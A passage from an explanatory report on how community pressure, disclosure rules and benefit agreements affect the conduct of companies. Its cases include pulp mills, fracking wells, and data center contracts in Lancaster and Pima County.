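The clearest example is a mill that spent $13 million on odor controls that no law required. Complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50 in the year of the interview, which had not yet ended. An official there said that the aim was "to pacify the community". A brochure could not have pacified people who smelled the mill every day, even though wanting to pacify them is the motive one would expect behind a gesture. In the model's terms, a gesture about odor has a value of r close to zero.

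Communities press companies about what they notice, which may not be what harms them most. Managers at a mill beside a busy highway worried about the stack's plume, which was 99.5 percent water. They considered condensers that would hide the steam but bring no economic benefit, to protect what one of them called the "business license".

Dioxin, a very toxic byproduct of bleaching pulp with chlorine, is much harder for neighbors to police because they can't smell it in a river. It became an issue in British Columbia in 1988 because chemists could by then detect tiny amounts of it, and tests found it in shellfish near the mills. The public had already heard that dioxin was dangerous. Gunningham and colleagues think that without this earlier publicity, the discovery would have been a footnote in an obscure journal.

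Greenpeace campaigned against the mills and organized a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, where some of their customers were. In 1991 the province ordered the mills to eliminate chlorinated organics, the group of compounds that includes dioxin, from their discharges by the end of 2002. The highest discharge rate among the province's mills fell from 6 kilograms of these compounds per ton of pulp in 1991 to about 0.7 by 1998. Local anger contributed to this fall, but it also took laboratory tests, a well-funded international campaign, foreign customers and a new law.

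The mills responded to pressure in different ways. One company offered a community better drinking water to "buy off" its objections to particular emissions. Others ran publicity campaigns in local schools. One mill mostly refused to talk to its neighbors, even though their opposition to its new waste dump might force it to ship the waste away at much greater cost. Location also mattered. A mill in plain view of downtown offices in a fairly large city faced several environmental groups and ran a very clean operation. Another mill in the same state, under the same regulations, was the main employer in an isolated company town, and its environmental performance was much worse.

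Even a willing company is limited by what it can afford. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated organics to 0.1 kilograms per ton, far below the limit that regulators later set. But the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors when the price of pulp fell, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian company that stopped using chlorine also lost money, because it did not find the customers it had expected to pay more for its pulp. Other managers took this as a warning. Companies can more easily afford binding commitments when a law imposes the same cost on their competitors.

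These findings rest on interviews, some of them with managers who had reason to present their mills as responsive. Gunningham and colleagues could not quantify the pressure each mill faced, and they chose three mills for their excellent reputations. The published version, *Social License and Environmental Protection* (2004), concludes that the interplay of social pressure and economic constraints explains companies' conduct better than fear of penalties or a sense of duty to obey the law. The evidence from the mills supports that conclusion fairly well, but 14 mills are too few to show how often social pressure works.

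### How often pressure changes conduct

A larger comparison suggests that the cost of conflict usually does not make a company change its conduct, at least when only major changes count. Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues (2021), in *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?*, collected 47 published case studies from 25 countries, mostly of mines but also of farms, pulp mills, dams and other projects. They scored each case on ten conditions, such as consultation and compensation, using a four-step scale from 0 to 1. They then checked which conditions, alone or together, consistently went with keeping a social license or with a change in conduct.

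In 36 of the 47 cases, the company had lost its social license, had never obtained it or was in danger of losing it. The company then made major changes in 12 of these cases and carried on much as before in the other 24. None of the 11 companies that kept their social license made a major change. Lacking a secure social license therefore seems necessary for a major change but far from sufficient.

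The figure of 12 depends on the definition of a major change, which required the company to scale back, delay or stop its project, or the government to forbid it. A project that went ahead "with adoption of minor changes" counted as unchanged, so a data center that installed quieter fans and opened on time would probably count as a failure. A delay counted as a success even if the company later built exactly what it had planned. Each case also covers only one point in time, and some of the 24 companies may have changed later.

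No single condition guaranteed a social license. The combination that reliably went with keeping one was a net economic benefit for people outside the company, adequate consultation and little media coverage, together with either few protests or weakly defined private property rights. Consultation stands out in the raw numbers:

| | Kept the social license | Lost it, never had it or in danger of losing it |
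| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate consultation | 11 | 6 |
| Inadequate consultation | 0 | 30 |

This result is less encouraging for communities than it looks, because under the scoring rules a company passed if it gave people relevant information about the project, even if it did not act on what they told it. All 11 projects that kept their social license also had a substantial effect on the environment, as did most of the others, so a company can evidently keep its neighbors' acceptance without protecting their environment.

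The media's role is harder to interpret. All 31 projects with extensive coverage were in trouble, but reporters tend to cover conflicts that already exist. Coverage may also help residents recognize an empty gesture, which would give a company good reason to prefer a town that gets little media attention.

A company made a major change and also paid people enough compensation in only one case. Dumbrell and colleagues suggest that payment may be an alternative to changing conduct, because people will put up with some pollution if the company pays them for it. Such a payment can be as binding as any other commitment without reducing the pollution.

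One person scored all of the cases, which makes the scores consistent but not necessarily right. Researchers also prefer to write about conflicts, so the 47 cases almost certainly include a higher proportion of failures than the industry as a whole. The share of cases that led to major changes might be higher or lower in an ordinary sample of projects.

### When exposure makes companies say less

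Economists use the term "private politics" for campaigns that press companies directly instead of going through the government. Much of the theory comes from David Baron. Henisz and colleagues report that Baron, Harjoto and Jo found in 2009 that campaigners pick "soft targets", presumably companies likely to give way. A company that concedes easily may attract more demands, which gives it a reason to look stubborn. Unlike national campaigners, residents can't choose their target and have to deal with whichever developer arrives. Campaigners may also back off from a company that is popular locally. Greenpeace considered a campaign against one of the pulp companies, met a hostile reaction from people living near the mill, and moved on.

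A campaign's effect on a company depends heavily on what campaigners punish. In a 2007 model by Baron and Diermeier, campaigners punish companies for bad outcomes, so a company can protect itself by doing less harm. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) examine campaigners who punish hypocrisy instead. A company can avoid that punishment by being honest, but also by keeping quiet.

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publicizing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad news. In their model, a company has two projects, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not learn the results before investors do, and can withhold them but not lie about them. If the company announces one success and says nothing about the other project, campaigners investigate. If they find that the company hid a failure, they penalize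 it, for example with a boycott.

If there is no penalty, a manager who knows of one success and one failure will always announce the success and hide the failure. Suppose a success makes the company worth $100 million more than a failure does. With a 50 percent chance of being caught and a penalty of $80 million, the expected penalty is $40 million. Some companies will still greenwash at that level, but none will once the expected penalty reaches $100 million.

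A company's reputation determines what it does instead. If investors expect a company to do badly, it gains a lot by announcing the success and loses little by admitting the failure, so it discloses both. A company with an excellent reputation gains little from one more success and would lose a lot by admitting a failure, so it discloses neither. Companies in between are the most tempted to greenwash when the penalty is moderate. More pressure reduces greenwash in every case, but it leads some companies to disclose more and others to "clam up".

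Silence works only if outsiders can believe the manager has nothing to report. When the penalty is high enough to end greenwash, the company stays silent if each project's chance of success is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance the manager knows how a project turned out. Suppose a company's projects succeed 80 percent of the time. If the manager learns only half of the results, the cutoff is 67 percent and the company says nothing. If the manager learns 90 percent of them, the cutoff rises to 91 percent and the company discloses both the success and the failure, because investors would take its silence as bad news. For this reason, Lyon and Maxwell favor policies that encourage companies to monitor their environmental effects. By the same reasoning, a town that requires a developer to install water meters and noise monitors makes it harder for the developer to stay silent, even before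 anyone orders it to publish the readings.

The theory has had mixed success in practice. Lyon later found that electric utilities were more likely to greenwash when they were growing or seeking approval for new projects, according to the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, and a data center developer is usually doing both. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public* reports that he had expected greenwash to decline but saw an "explosion" of it in the early 2020s. The expected penalty may still have been too low to deter it. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) notes that researchers know relatively little about when companies have the strongest incentives to mislead.

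A developer's silence about its record can be nearly as unhelpful to a host community as greenwash. If careful developers stop discussing their records for fear of being called hypocrites, residents have fewer ways to distinguish them from careless ones. Symbolic gestures then persuade more people than they should, and developers have less reason to make binding commitments.

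## What benefit agreements bind companies to do

A community that distrusts a developer's announcements can ask for a community benefits agreement, a contract that commits the developer to provide money or services to the host community or to limit its own operations. Courts can usually enforce these agreements, so they are a likely place to find substantive commitments. However, most data center agreements that have become public are more exact about money than about noise, water or energy.

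### Who signs, and who can sue

According to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*, the developer usually promises specified benefits, and in return the community promises to support the project or at least stop opposing it, for example by dropping a lawsuit. A local government can offer things that residents cannot, such as public land, a tax break or a promise not to change the zoning rules.

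The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* distinguishes public agreements, which a local government signs, from private ones, which the developer signs with a coalition of residents, unions or campaign groups. Private agreements are still rare for data centers. In general, only the parties to a contract can sue over it, so residents who think the developer has broken a public agreement have to persuade their officials to act. Under a private agreement, they can sue for themselves, but they have to pay the lawyers, and outsiders may not know whom the coalition represents.

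State law can take away some of these options. According to the World Resources Institute, Tennessee forbids local governments to require a benefits agreement as a condition of state incentives, and Texas prevents them from requiring or enforcing such agreements at all. Community groups in those states may have to negotiate with developers on their own.

An agreement's value to the community also depends on which company signs it. Developers often set up a separate company for each data center, with few assets besides the building. If only that company signs, and it later goes bankrupt or sells the site, the community may be left with a worthless contract. The World Resources Institute recommends that the parent company sign too, and that every obligation pass to any later buyer or tenant.

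Mining companies have signed similar contracts for decades. These contracts, called impact and benefit agreements, are usually with Indigenous communities and typically cover payments, jobs, business for local firms and environmental protection. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist who has studied them in Australia and Canada, found that their environmental terms vary widely. Some restrict rights the community already had. Others only repeat the company's duty to obey the law, and a few let the community act on its own when it finds a problem.

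Investors appear to value such agreements most when the community could otherwise disrupt the project. In a 2017 study of Canadian mines, Sinziana Dorobantu and Kate Odziemkowska found that an agreement raised a company's share price more when the Indigenous community had strong property rights and a history of protest. As with the gold mines in *Spinning Gold*, a higher share price does not show that the company changed its conduct.

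The Good Neighbor Agreement at the Stillwater platinum and palladium mine in Montana is a private agreement with unusually strong checks. Three citizens' groups signed it with the mining company in 2000. The company pays for independent environmental audits and for experts to advise the groups, and the groups can enforce the contract themselves. The parties have amended it several times as the mine's operations and the community's concerns changed. None of the public data center agreements described below gives residents comparable power.

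### What ten data center agreements contain

The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. The federation, a policy research group, had to file public records requests to get nine of them. Most have names such as "development agreement", and only Lancaster, Pennsylvania, called its contract a community benefits agreement. The federation describes all ten as executed but notes that some terms in St. Louis may still be under negotiation.

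It sorted their contents into 15 policy areas and counted how many agreements mention each one. The areas that most affect residents were:

| Policy area | Agreements that mention it |
| --- | --- |
| Taxes | 9 |
| Financial contributions | 8 |
| Employment | 7 |
| Energy | 6 |
| Water | 6 |
| Noise | 5 |
| Lighting | 3 |
| Electronic waste | 2 |

These counts overstate the environmental terms, because an agreement counts as mentioning energy even if it requires nothing. In DeKalb, Illinois, clean energy is optional. Festus, Missouri, postponed most of its water terms to later plans, and its noise limit is the one already in the city code. The developer in St. Louis must make "reasonable efforts" to get half its electricity from renewable sources within five years. If it fails, it need only "endeavor" to buy renewable energy credits, according to Columbia Law School. These credits certify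 that someone generated a given amount of renewable electricity.

Frederick County, Maryland, obtained stronger terms. The developer there accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, stricter than the 70 that zoning would have allowed. It also agreed to pay for a new system to supply recycled wastewater for cooling and, once that system can do so, to cut its maximum allocation of drinking water from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000. It will contribute more than $110 million to schools, parks, farmland preservation and other projects.

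None of the 15 policy areas concerns AI models, and the federation lists no term about how an AI developer tests, secures or releases them. A local contract can cover more than what happens on the site. In Frederick County, for example, the developer has to support future state legislation that would tax equipment like its own. But many of the companies that sign these agreements are landlords with no say over their tenants' models. In Lancaster, the signatories are three property companies, and their first tenant, CoreWeave, sells computing power to other businesses.

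### The price of an $18 million fund

Many of the payments come with tax breaks that may be worth much more. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project. The city expects the data center to generate up to $1 billion in property taxes and will refund 70 percent of its share for 20 years, subject to limits. The federation estimates the refund at $529 million, or about $29 for every dollar the company pays into the fund.

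The federation's rule of thumb is that a fund should be at least as large as the tax break given in exchange for it. Cedar Rapids's fund falls $511 million short. The city may still gain from the deal if the company would have built elsewhere without the rebate. On these estimates, the city keeps about $471 million in tax and receives $18 million for the fund, or $489 million in all. With no rebate and no fund, it would have collected $1 billion if the company came and nothing if it didn't. The city would therefore have collected more on average by refusing the rebate if the chance of the company coming anyway was above 49 percent. This calculation ignores the cost of serving the site and the timing of the payments, but the value of the deal still depends on how credible the company's threat to leave was.

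In Festus, the developer owes $40 million over ten years only if it receives its tax abatement. By contrast, Lancaster gave its developer no city tax break. The St. Louis developer will also seek no abatement, and it will pay $30 for each square foot it builds, or almost $16 million.

St. Louis also made the developer partly responsible for its own tax forecasts. The city expects $432.3 million in local taxes over ten years. From 2029, it will compare each year's receipts with the forecast, and the developer will owe 15 percent of any shortfall, or about $65 million in total if the data center produced no local tax. The city would bear the other 85 percent, but the developer still has a reason not to exaggerate its forecasts.

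The federation concludes that none of the ten agreements contains a binding requirement on employment, only projections. Its own entries contradict this:

- El Paso, Texas, can reduce the developer's tax rebate if the data center has fewer than 50 full-time employees.
- In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer must create 70 jobs, with an average wage of at least $100,000, or make additional payments in place of taxes.
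- The developer in St. Louis owes damages if it hires fewer people than it agreed to.

Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) adds that the tax break in Cedar Rapids depends on at least 31 full-time jobs paying $26.20 an hour or more. A company that loses money when it misses a target has a binding commitment, even if nobody can order it to hire. The federation is right, though, that many job promises are weak. Pima County, Arizona, for example, has only projections.

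These penalties may enforce very little. The tax rebates from the city and county of El Paso are worth around $110 million for the first phase, or $2.2 million for each of the 50 jobs. A data center needs some staff anyway, so a company can easily promise jobs it had already planned to fill.

### Lancaster's contract

Lancaster had little power to refuse its data centers. In February 2025 the city's zoning officer advised the developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, that the existing rules allowed them, and demolition began that summer. But the city was preparing stricter zoning rules, and the November draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) exempts the project from them. The exemption covers the western campus only if its owner submits development plans within two years. The exemption gave Chirisa a reason to sign even though it did not need the city's permission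 for this use of the land.

The owners agreed to contribute $20 million, half to a local foundation for economic development and half to a city fund for clean energy and sustainability. All of the money depends on two buildings on the eastern campus. For each building, the owners pay $5 million when its construction financing closes and another $5 million within 30 days of it starting operations. If they never build the second, they would contribute only $10 million.

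A letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on demand, backs these contributions. If an owner misses a payment, the city can collect from the bank instead of suing the owner. In place of the letter, the city may accept a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million. Either arrangement reduces the city's risk when the owner is a company with few assets besides a building.

Other promises have no money set aside to back them, but the city can ask a court to enforce them. It must first give the owner 30 days, and sometimes 60, to fix the problem. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* describes an order to stop operations as the strongest available remedy. Most obligations last 20 years, and a buyer has to take them over. Residents cannot enforce any of them, because the draft agreement rules out enforcement by third parties.

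The water limit is the clearest environmental promise. Neither campus may use more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day, whereas the previous user averaged between 100,000 and 125,000. But the limit may not change the owners' plans. WITF's *Data centers' water allotment to be 80% less than former printing plant's* (2025) quotes a Chirisa executive who said that the cooling systems would use no municipal water. Companies that don't return their water to the river basin also need a regional commission's approval to use more than 20,000 gallons a day. With about 150 workers expected at each campus, the limit allows 133 gallons per worker per day, which is generous for kitchens and bathrooms. The limit would still be useful if a later owner wanted to switch to a cooling system that uses more water.

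Under the clean-energy promise, all of the electricity must be "derived from clean energy sources", but owners can meet this requirement by buying certificates from anywhere in the United States. If an owner shows before opening that it has a ten-year contract for 100 percent clean energy, the city treats the promise as satisfied for the full 20 years. An owner with a contract for at least 80 percent can instead make a single payment of $2.5 million for a building on the eastern campus or $5 million for one on the western campus. These payments double if the contract covers at least 60 percent but less than 80 percent. A separate $10 million letter of credit backs the payments. Below 60 percent, an owner doesn't have the payment option and must meet the full requirement every year or face the city in court.

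Whether these payments are large enough depends on how much electricity the buildings use, which the agreement does not state. An eastern building that drew 100 megawatts around the clock would use about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so the last 20 percent would come to 1.75 million megawatt-hours over ten years. A certificate normally covers one megawatt-hour, so the owner would save money by buying certificates if they cost less than about $1.43 each, and by paying the $2.5 million if they cost more. The owner of a building that used more electricity would have more reason to pay.

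Columbia Law School and the federation both criticize the noise terms for setting no limit in decibels, but the draft does provide a way to derive one. Each campus must be no louder at nearby homes than the quietest hour engineers measured there before construction, with separate figures for day and night. That standard could be demanding, but it will be hard to enforce because the city can demand a new test only after a complaint it considers reasonable, and at most once every two years. Columbia Law School also points out that the limit applies to each campus separately, so the two together might exceed it.

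The air-quality terms mostly repeat existing law, but they also require the owners to fit pollution controls to their backup generators. The owners must "reasonably maximize" their use of rainwater and make "good faith efforts" to hire locally, though a judge would have little to enforce in either requirement.

### Pima County's contract

Pima County gave up most of its leverage before it had a benefits agreement. In June 2025 its supervisors approved the rezoning and sale of 290 acres near Tucson for a data center complex called Project Blue. Tucson's council then voted unanimously against the project, but the sale contract let the developer, Beale Infrastructure, proceed without the city. Scott (2025) explains in *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project* that the county had expected some of the developer's promises to go into an agreement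 with Tucson and had to find another way to secure them.

In November Beale announced that it would match all of its electricity use with renewable energy and invest $15 million in the community. AZ Luminaria's *Project Blue developer pledges $15M in local investments* (2025) reports that the county administrator, Jan Lesher, wrote a memo complaining that the pledge lacked details and asking for an enforceable agreement. The supervisors approved one 3–2 on December 16.

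The new agreement has some binding terms. The data center must use air cooling, with water only for purposes such as kitchens and bathrooms. Each year an independent verifier, whom both sides must approve, will check whether Beale has matched its energy use. Scott, who chaired the board, called this verification a significant accomplishment. Lancaster has no equivalent check and relies on the owners' own yearly report to the council.

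But Pima County can do little if the verifier finds a failure. Beale only has to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to match its energy use, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County supervisors approve agreement outlining Beale's commitments on Project Blue* (2025). The federation reports that if the county thinks Beale has not done so, the two sides must discuss the dispute and then take it to a mediator whose proposals neither has to accept, and they cannot take it to court.

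For other disputes, the county can sue but cannot seek specific performance (a court order to do what the contract requires) or indirect or punitive damages. If Beale installed water cooling, for example, the county might have to prove a direct financial loss, which would be difficult if the damage was to an aquifer.

The content of the energy promise also weakened. In its November letter, Beale said it would seek to speed up development of new renewable plants for the local grid, at its own cost. By December it planned to meet the promise with renewable energy credits, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Buying credits from existing plants may add no renewable electricity to the grid.

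Even the $15 million is not certain. Beale presented it as an initial donation of $5 million and another $10 million during later phases, but the federation reads the agreement as treating these figures as projections and letting Beale decide when and how to pay them. Andrés Cano called the agreement a "press release with an exit door" and was one of the two supervisors who voted against it.

The federation records no gallon limit on water use. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that the company that owns the project's wells has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet a year, or about 86,000 gallons a day. That limit comes from the state rather than the county's agreement, and the data center may never need that much water.

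The five tests show where the main promises differ:

| Test | Lancaster: city water | Lancaster: clean energy | Pima: renewable energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it specific? | Yes: 20,000 gallons a day for each campus | Yes: 100 percent, with fixed payments for some shortfalls | Partly: 100 percent, but only "commercially reasonable efforts" |
| Is it costly? | Doubtful: the developer planned to cool without city water | Somewhat: certificates are enough | Somewhat: certificates are enough |
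| Can outsiders check it? | Yes: the city supplies the water | Partly: the owners report to the council | Yes: an independent verifier checks every year |
| Does breach carry a penalty? | Yes: a court order | Yes: payments from a letter of credit, or a court order | No: only non-binding mediation |
| Does it outlast construction? | Yes: 20 years, including later owners | Partly: a ten-year contract satisfies the 20-year promise | Unclear: the federation found no terms on a sale to an outside buyer |

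Lancaster's contract is clearly stronger, mainly because the city can enforce it. It is less clear that either contract makes the developer do much it had not already planned. Lancaster got better terms even though its zoning already allowed the buildings, perhaps because the developer still wanted protection from the new zoning rules. Pima County had much less left to offer by December.

### Do these agreements replace regulation?

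The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that a few people can trade away a whole community's bargaining power for concessions the others never agreed to. An agreement also covers only one project, so the next developer owes the community nothing under it. The institute prefers legislation, which protects everyone.

People in both Lancaster and Pima County disagreed about their agreements. The Lancaster Chamber (2025) and three other business and civic organizations wrote to the city council in support. A local group, Lancaster Stands Up, complained that it received a version of the text only two days before the vote. In Pima County, construction workers spoke for the project and others opposed it. But people there had been arguing about Project Blue for months before the county had an agreement, so the agreement did not cause the split. AI Now's argument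 is more persuasive where officials negotiate in private and then present the result as the community's consent.

The contracts themselves provide better evidence that agreements can displace regulation. Lancaster exempted its data centers from the zoning rules it was about to adopt. DeKalb's developers can choose whether to follow ordinances the city passes later. In Frederick County, any new restriction that undermines the developer's ability to build is automatically a breach by the county. These governments traded away some of their power to make rules, and they may regret it if an unforeseen harm emerges.

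Signing an agreement does not always stop a government from regulating. Cree (2026), in *Pima County to revise data center rules*, reports that in September 2026 the county's supervisors tightened their general policies on secrecy agreements and on environmental reviews of economic development projects. Officials who spoke to the federation also said an agreement should supplement an ordinance. A zoning rule can set a noise limit for every data center, and a contract can deal with a particular site's wells or roads.

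Greg LeRoy directs Good Jobs First, a group that monitors economic development subsidies and helped publish the first manual on community benefits agreements. In *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*, LeRoy (2026) warns that developers have used such agreements to whitewash bad deals. Before communities negotiate over local benefits, he wants states to end tax exemptions for data centers, protect other electricity customers from the cost of new power plants, and require 90 days' notice that names the company that will use the building. The Cedar Rapids figures support his worry about taxes, since the $18 million fund is easier to publicize than the $529 million rebate.

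Brookings argues for agreements partly because local opposition could slow construction and the growth of AI unless companies address residents' concerns. It recommends public, legally binding contracts with measurable terms and tax breaks that depend on results. The World Resources Institute is more cautious. It wants zoning and nuisance laws to set minimum standards, and sees agreements as the main defense where those laws are weak or missing. It also accepts that some communities would not welcome a data center under any agreement.

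The two sides disagree more about what a community would have without an agreement than about what a good agreement contains. Lancaster could not have refused its data centers under the existing rules, and work on the eastern campus had already started. For that campus at least, an enforceable contract was probably better than anything the city could have achieved by legislating that late. A county that can still pass a strict ordinance or has to approve a rezoning gives up more by signing, and should expect more in return than a fund and a promise of reasonable efforts.

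Cochise County, Arizona, is now in that stronger position. SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion data center near the town of Willcox and needs a permit from the county, which has scheduled a hearing for December 9, 2026. At a town hall with the state's attorney general, residents called for binding pledges on water, power and jobs (Davis, 2026, *Residents seek binding pledges on SpaceX data center near Willcox*). The head of a local utility has said that SpaceX won't commit in writing to renewable energy (Davis, *Utility CEO*). Unlike the property companies in Lancaster, SpaceX develops AI models and could make promises about them, but residents asked for pledges about the data center's local effects.

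## Whether disclosure won by local pressure changes conduct

Residents worried about a data center often start by asking for information, such as who will use the building and how much water it will need. Disclosure can be an easy concession for a developer, because publishing its water use does not oblige it to use less. Whether the developer changes anything depends on what other people do with the information.

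Suppose a town wants to find out whether a data center is straining its water supply, and to stop it if so. Several things have to go right:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | A meter records how much water the building draws each day | The building has its own wells, and only the company reads the meters |
| Publish | The town posts monthly figures for that building | The company releases one total for all its data centers, or calls the figure a trade secret |
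| Read | A reporter, council member or regulator notices a problem | The county has no newspaper, or the figures come out after the last vote |
| Act | Somebody makes high water use expensive for the company | The permit has no limit, and the council has nothing left to refuse |

An accurate figure can still be useless if it comes in the wrong form. A data center that draws 300,000 gallons every day uses about 110 million gallons a year, and so does one that draws 1.2 million gallons a day for the three hottest months and nothing otherwise. An annual total would not distinguish them, though only the second is likely to leave a town short of water in August.

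### Fracking companies had to report, and streams became less salty

The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. Very salty wastewater comes back up and can leak or spill into streams. In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from a federal law that would have made companies keep records of the chemicals they injected. Between 2010 and 2015, many states responded to public concern by requiring companies to report, for each new well, their name, the exact location, the dates of the work, the volume of water and the chemicals in the fluid.

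*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) combines records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of rivers, streams, lakes and ponds from 2006 to 2019. It tracks four substances that are highly concentrated in fracking wastewater: barium, strontium, chloride and bromide. Because states adopted their disclosure rules at different times, the study could compare watersheds (areas that drain to a common point) with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each rule took effect.

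Concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent in the watersheds with fracking, relative to those without it, though the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Another version of the paper, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), gives a range of 9 to 17 percent.

Several checks suggest that the rules caused the fall. Watersheds with only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover, showed no significant improvement, and neither did water-quality measures that have little to do with fracking. Concentrations usually spike between three and six months after drilling begins, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22 percent. In the four states with suitable records, spills and similar incidents became 5 to 6 percent less frequent. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90 percent of the improvement came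 from polluting less at each well.

Bonetti and colleagues cite estimates that better well construction and wastewater treatment add about $2.4 million to a well that costs between $4 million and $12 million, though they do not know how many companies took these precautions. The benefit of the precautions is harder to value. In earlier work, the same researchers found that fracking's effect on surface water was widespread but well below toxic levels.

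Local pressure seems to explain much of the change. After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more articles about fracking and the environment, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that already had a local newspaper, areas that already had an environmental group, and places where press coverage or volunteering increased after the rules. It also improved more where publicly traded companies owned a larger share of the wells, and where states set shorter filing deadlines.

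The evidence that the disclosure rules led to cleaner water is fairly convincing. Public anger could have produced both, but Bonetti and colleagues found that press coverage, volunteering and protests rose after the rules rather than before them, and their results held when they accounted for other regulations on drilling and wastewater. The role of newspapers and campaign groups is less certain, because places that have them differ from other places in many ways.

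The pollution that decreased was salt, which companies did not have to report. The forms covered the chemicals they put down the well, while most of the salt comes from deep rock and returns in the wastewater. Companies did report using fewer hazardous chemicals, but water quality improved about as much where the mix became much less toxic as where it hardly changed. It more likely improved because companies took more care, expecting attention now that people could see who was drilling, where and when.

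If disclosure won by local pressure does change conduct, the name of the company behind a data center and the date of the next hearing may be as useful to residents as figures on its water use. Developers have often kept the name and date secret.

### Voluntary figures and missing readers

Most fracking companies file their forms on the website FracFocus, which opened in 2011. Some companies disclosed their chemicals before their state required it, but Bonetti and colleagues describe these voluntary disclosures as "limited and selected". A company could choose not to file if its list of chemicals was embarrassing. The study does not separately measure the effect of voluntary filing on water quality. But in states that adopted their rules after FracFocus opened, the improvement was in addition to any that voluntary filing had already produced.

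The mandatory forms had gaps too. Every state let companies withhold the name of a chemical as a trade secret, although they still had to report the amount. Water quality improved more in states that made this exemption harder to get, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that knowing who drilled a well matters more than knowing which chemicals they used.

The format of the disclosures mattered more. SkyTruth, an environmental group that used the data, complained for years that FracFocus was hard to search. In May 2015 the site began to publish its records in machine-readable form. Bonetti and colleagues identified three major improvements to the website and found that salt concentrations fell further as the site improved. Outsiders could do more with the data, even though companies did not have to disclose any new kind of information.

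Companies that choose which figures to publish can greenwash by leaving out the worst ones. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou studied this in public companies from many countries. For each company, they compared the share of environmental indicators it published with the share of its environmental damage that those indicators covered. A company might publish eight of ten indicators, but if the missing two account for 70 percent of its damage, the report covers only 30 percent.

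The study found that the most environmentally damaging companies were less likely to report selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This is encouraging for a town with active residents and a good newspaper. But the study measures how honestly companies report, and a company can report honestly without polluting any less.

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which began in the early 2000s, shows how much disclosure can achieve when the people who read it have little power. Countries that join publish what their governments receive from oil, gas and mining companies. In its classic form, the companies also report what they paid, and an independent administrator compares the two figures. A difference may mean that an official has stolen money.

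Research on the initiative's effects is mixed. Siri Rustad, Philippe Le Billon and Päivi Lujala reviewed evaluations of it in 2017 and concluded that it had succeeded in establishing itself and setting a reporting standard, but had done less to help citizens hold governments to account. Governments choose whether to join, so a country that improves afterwards may already have been reforming. Citizens who learn that money is missing still need a court, a free press or a fair election to act on it.

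### Officials who could not speak

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, can keep residents from learning that there is a project to ask about. Amazon's cloud computing division signed one with Pima County in March 2023 for Project Blue. According to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026), the county could not reveal even that the talks existed without the company's written consent, unless public-records law required it. The supervisors approved the rezoning 27 months after the agreement was signed.

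Nondisclosure agreements are common. A Gulf States Newsroom investigation found that dozens of elected officials in Louisiana had signed them for large projects, including Amazon and Meta data centers (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Residents near Boyce, Louisiana, were surprised to learn of a project that officials had negotiated in secret (Hawkins, 2026, *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals*).

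Developers have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps them communicate with residents, told Saxena that they don't want competing towns to know which properties they are considering. They also want to protect their financing, engineering designs and the names of possible tenants. These reasons are strongest while a developer is still comparing sites, and much weaker once it has chosen one and is asking for a tax break, because officials are then bargaining with public money. McDonald also called data centers the "worst kept secret ever" because the workers on site tell the whole town, but the town may have cast its last vote by then.

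In 2026 several of the largest companies gave up these agreements. Microsoft announced in March that it would stop signing them with local governments, after five communities in Wisconsin had signed agreements for possible data centers. On September 29 Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle about their agreements, according to Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). Three days later Amazon announced that it had stopped using them, as part of a wider set of commitments that it had probably been preparing since before Raskin wrote.

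Google has also stopped, and Meta was still "reviewing" its use of such agreements in late October, according to *Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft promise less secrets, more money* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI made a similar pledge in the week of the November elections but kept narrow protections for confidential business information.

Public pressure clearly contributed to these promises, but crediting any one town is harder because the companies were also facing journalists, members of Congress and an election in which data centers had become an issue.

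Amazon's promise does reasonably well on some of the five tests. Its wording is fairly specific: "We no longer use nondisclosure agreements with the government agencies we work with". Outsiders can check it, because an agreement that a county signs is normally a public record. Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026) points out that a single agreement dated after October 2 would show that Amazon had broken its word. But Amazon named no penalty and can change its policy at any time. Amazon also probably gives up little by making the promise if news of its projects was getting out anyway.

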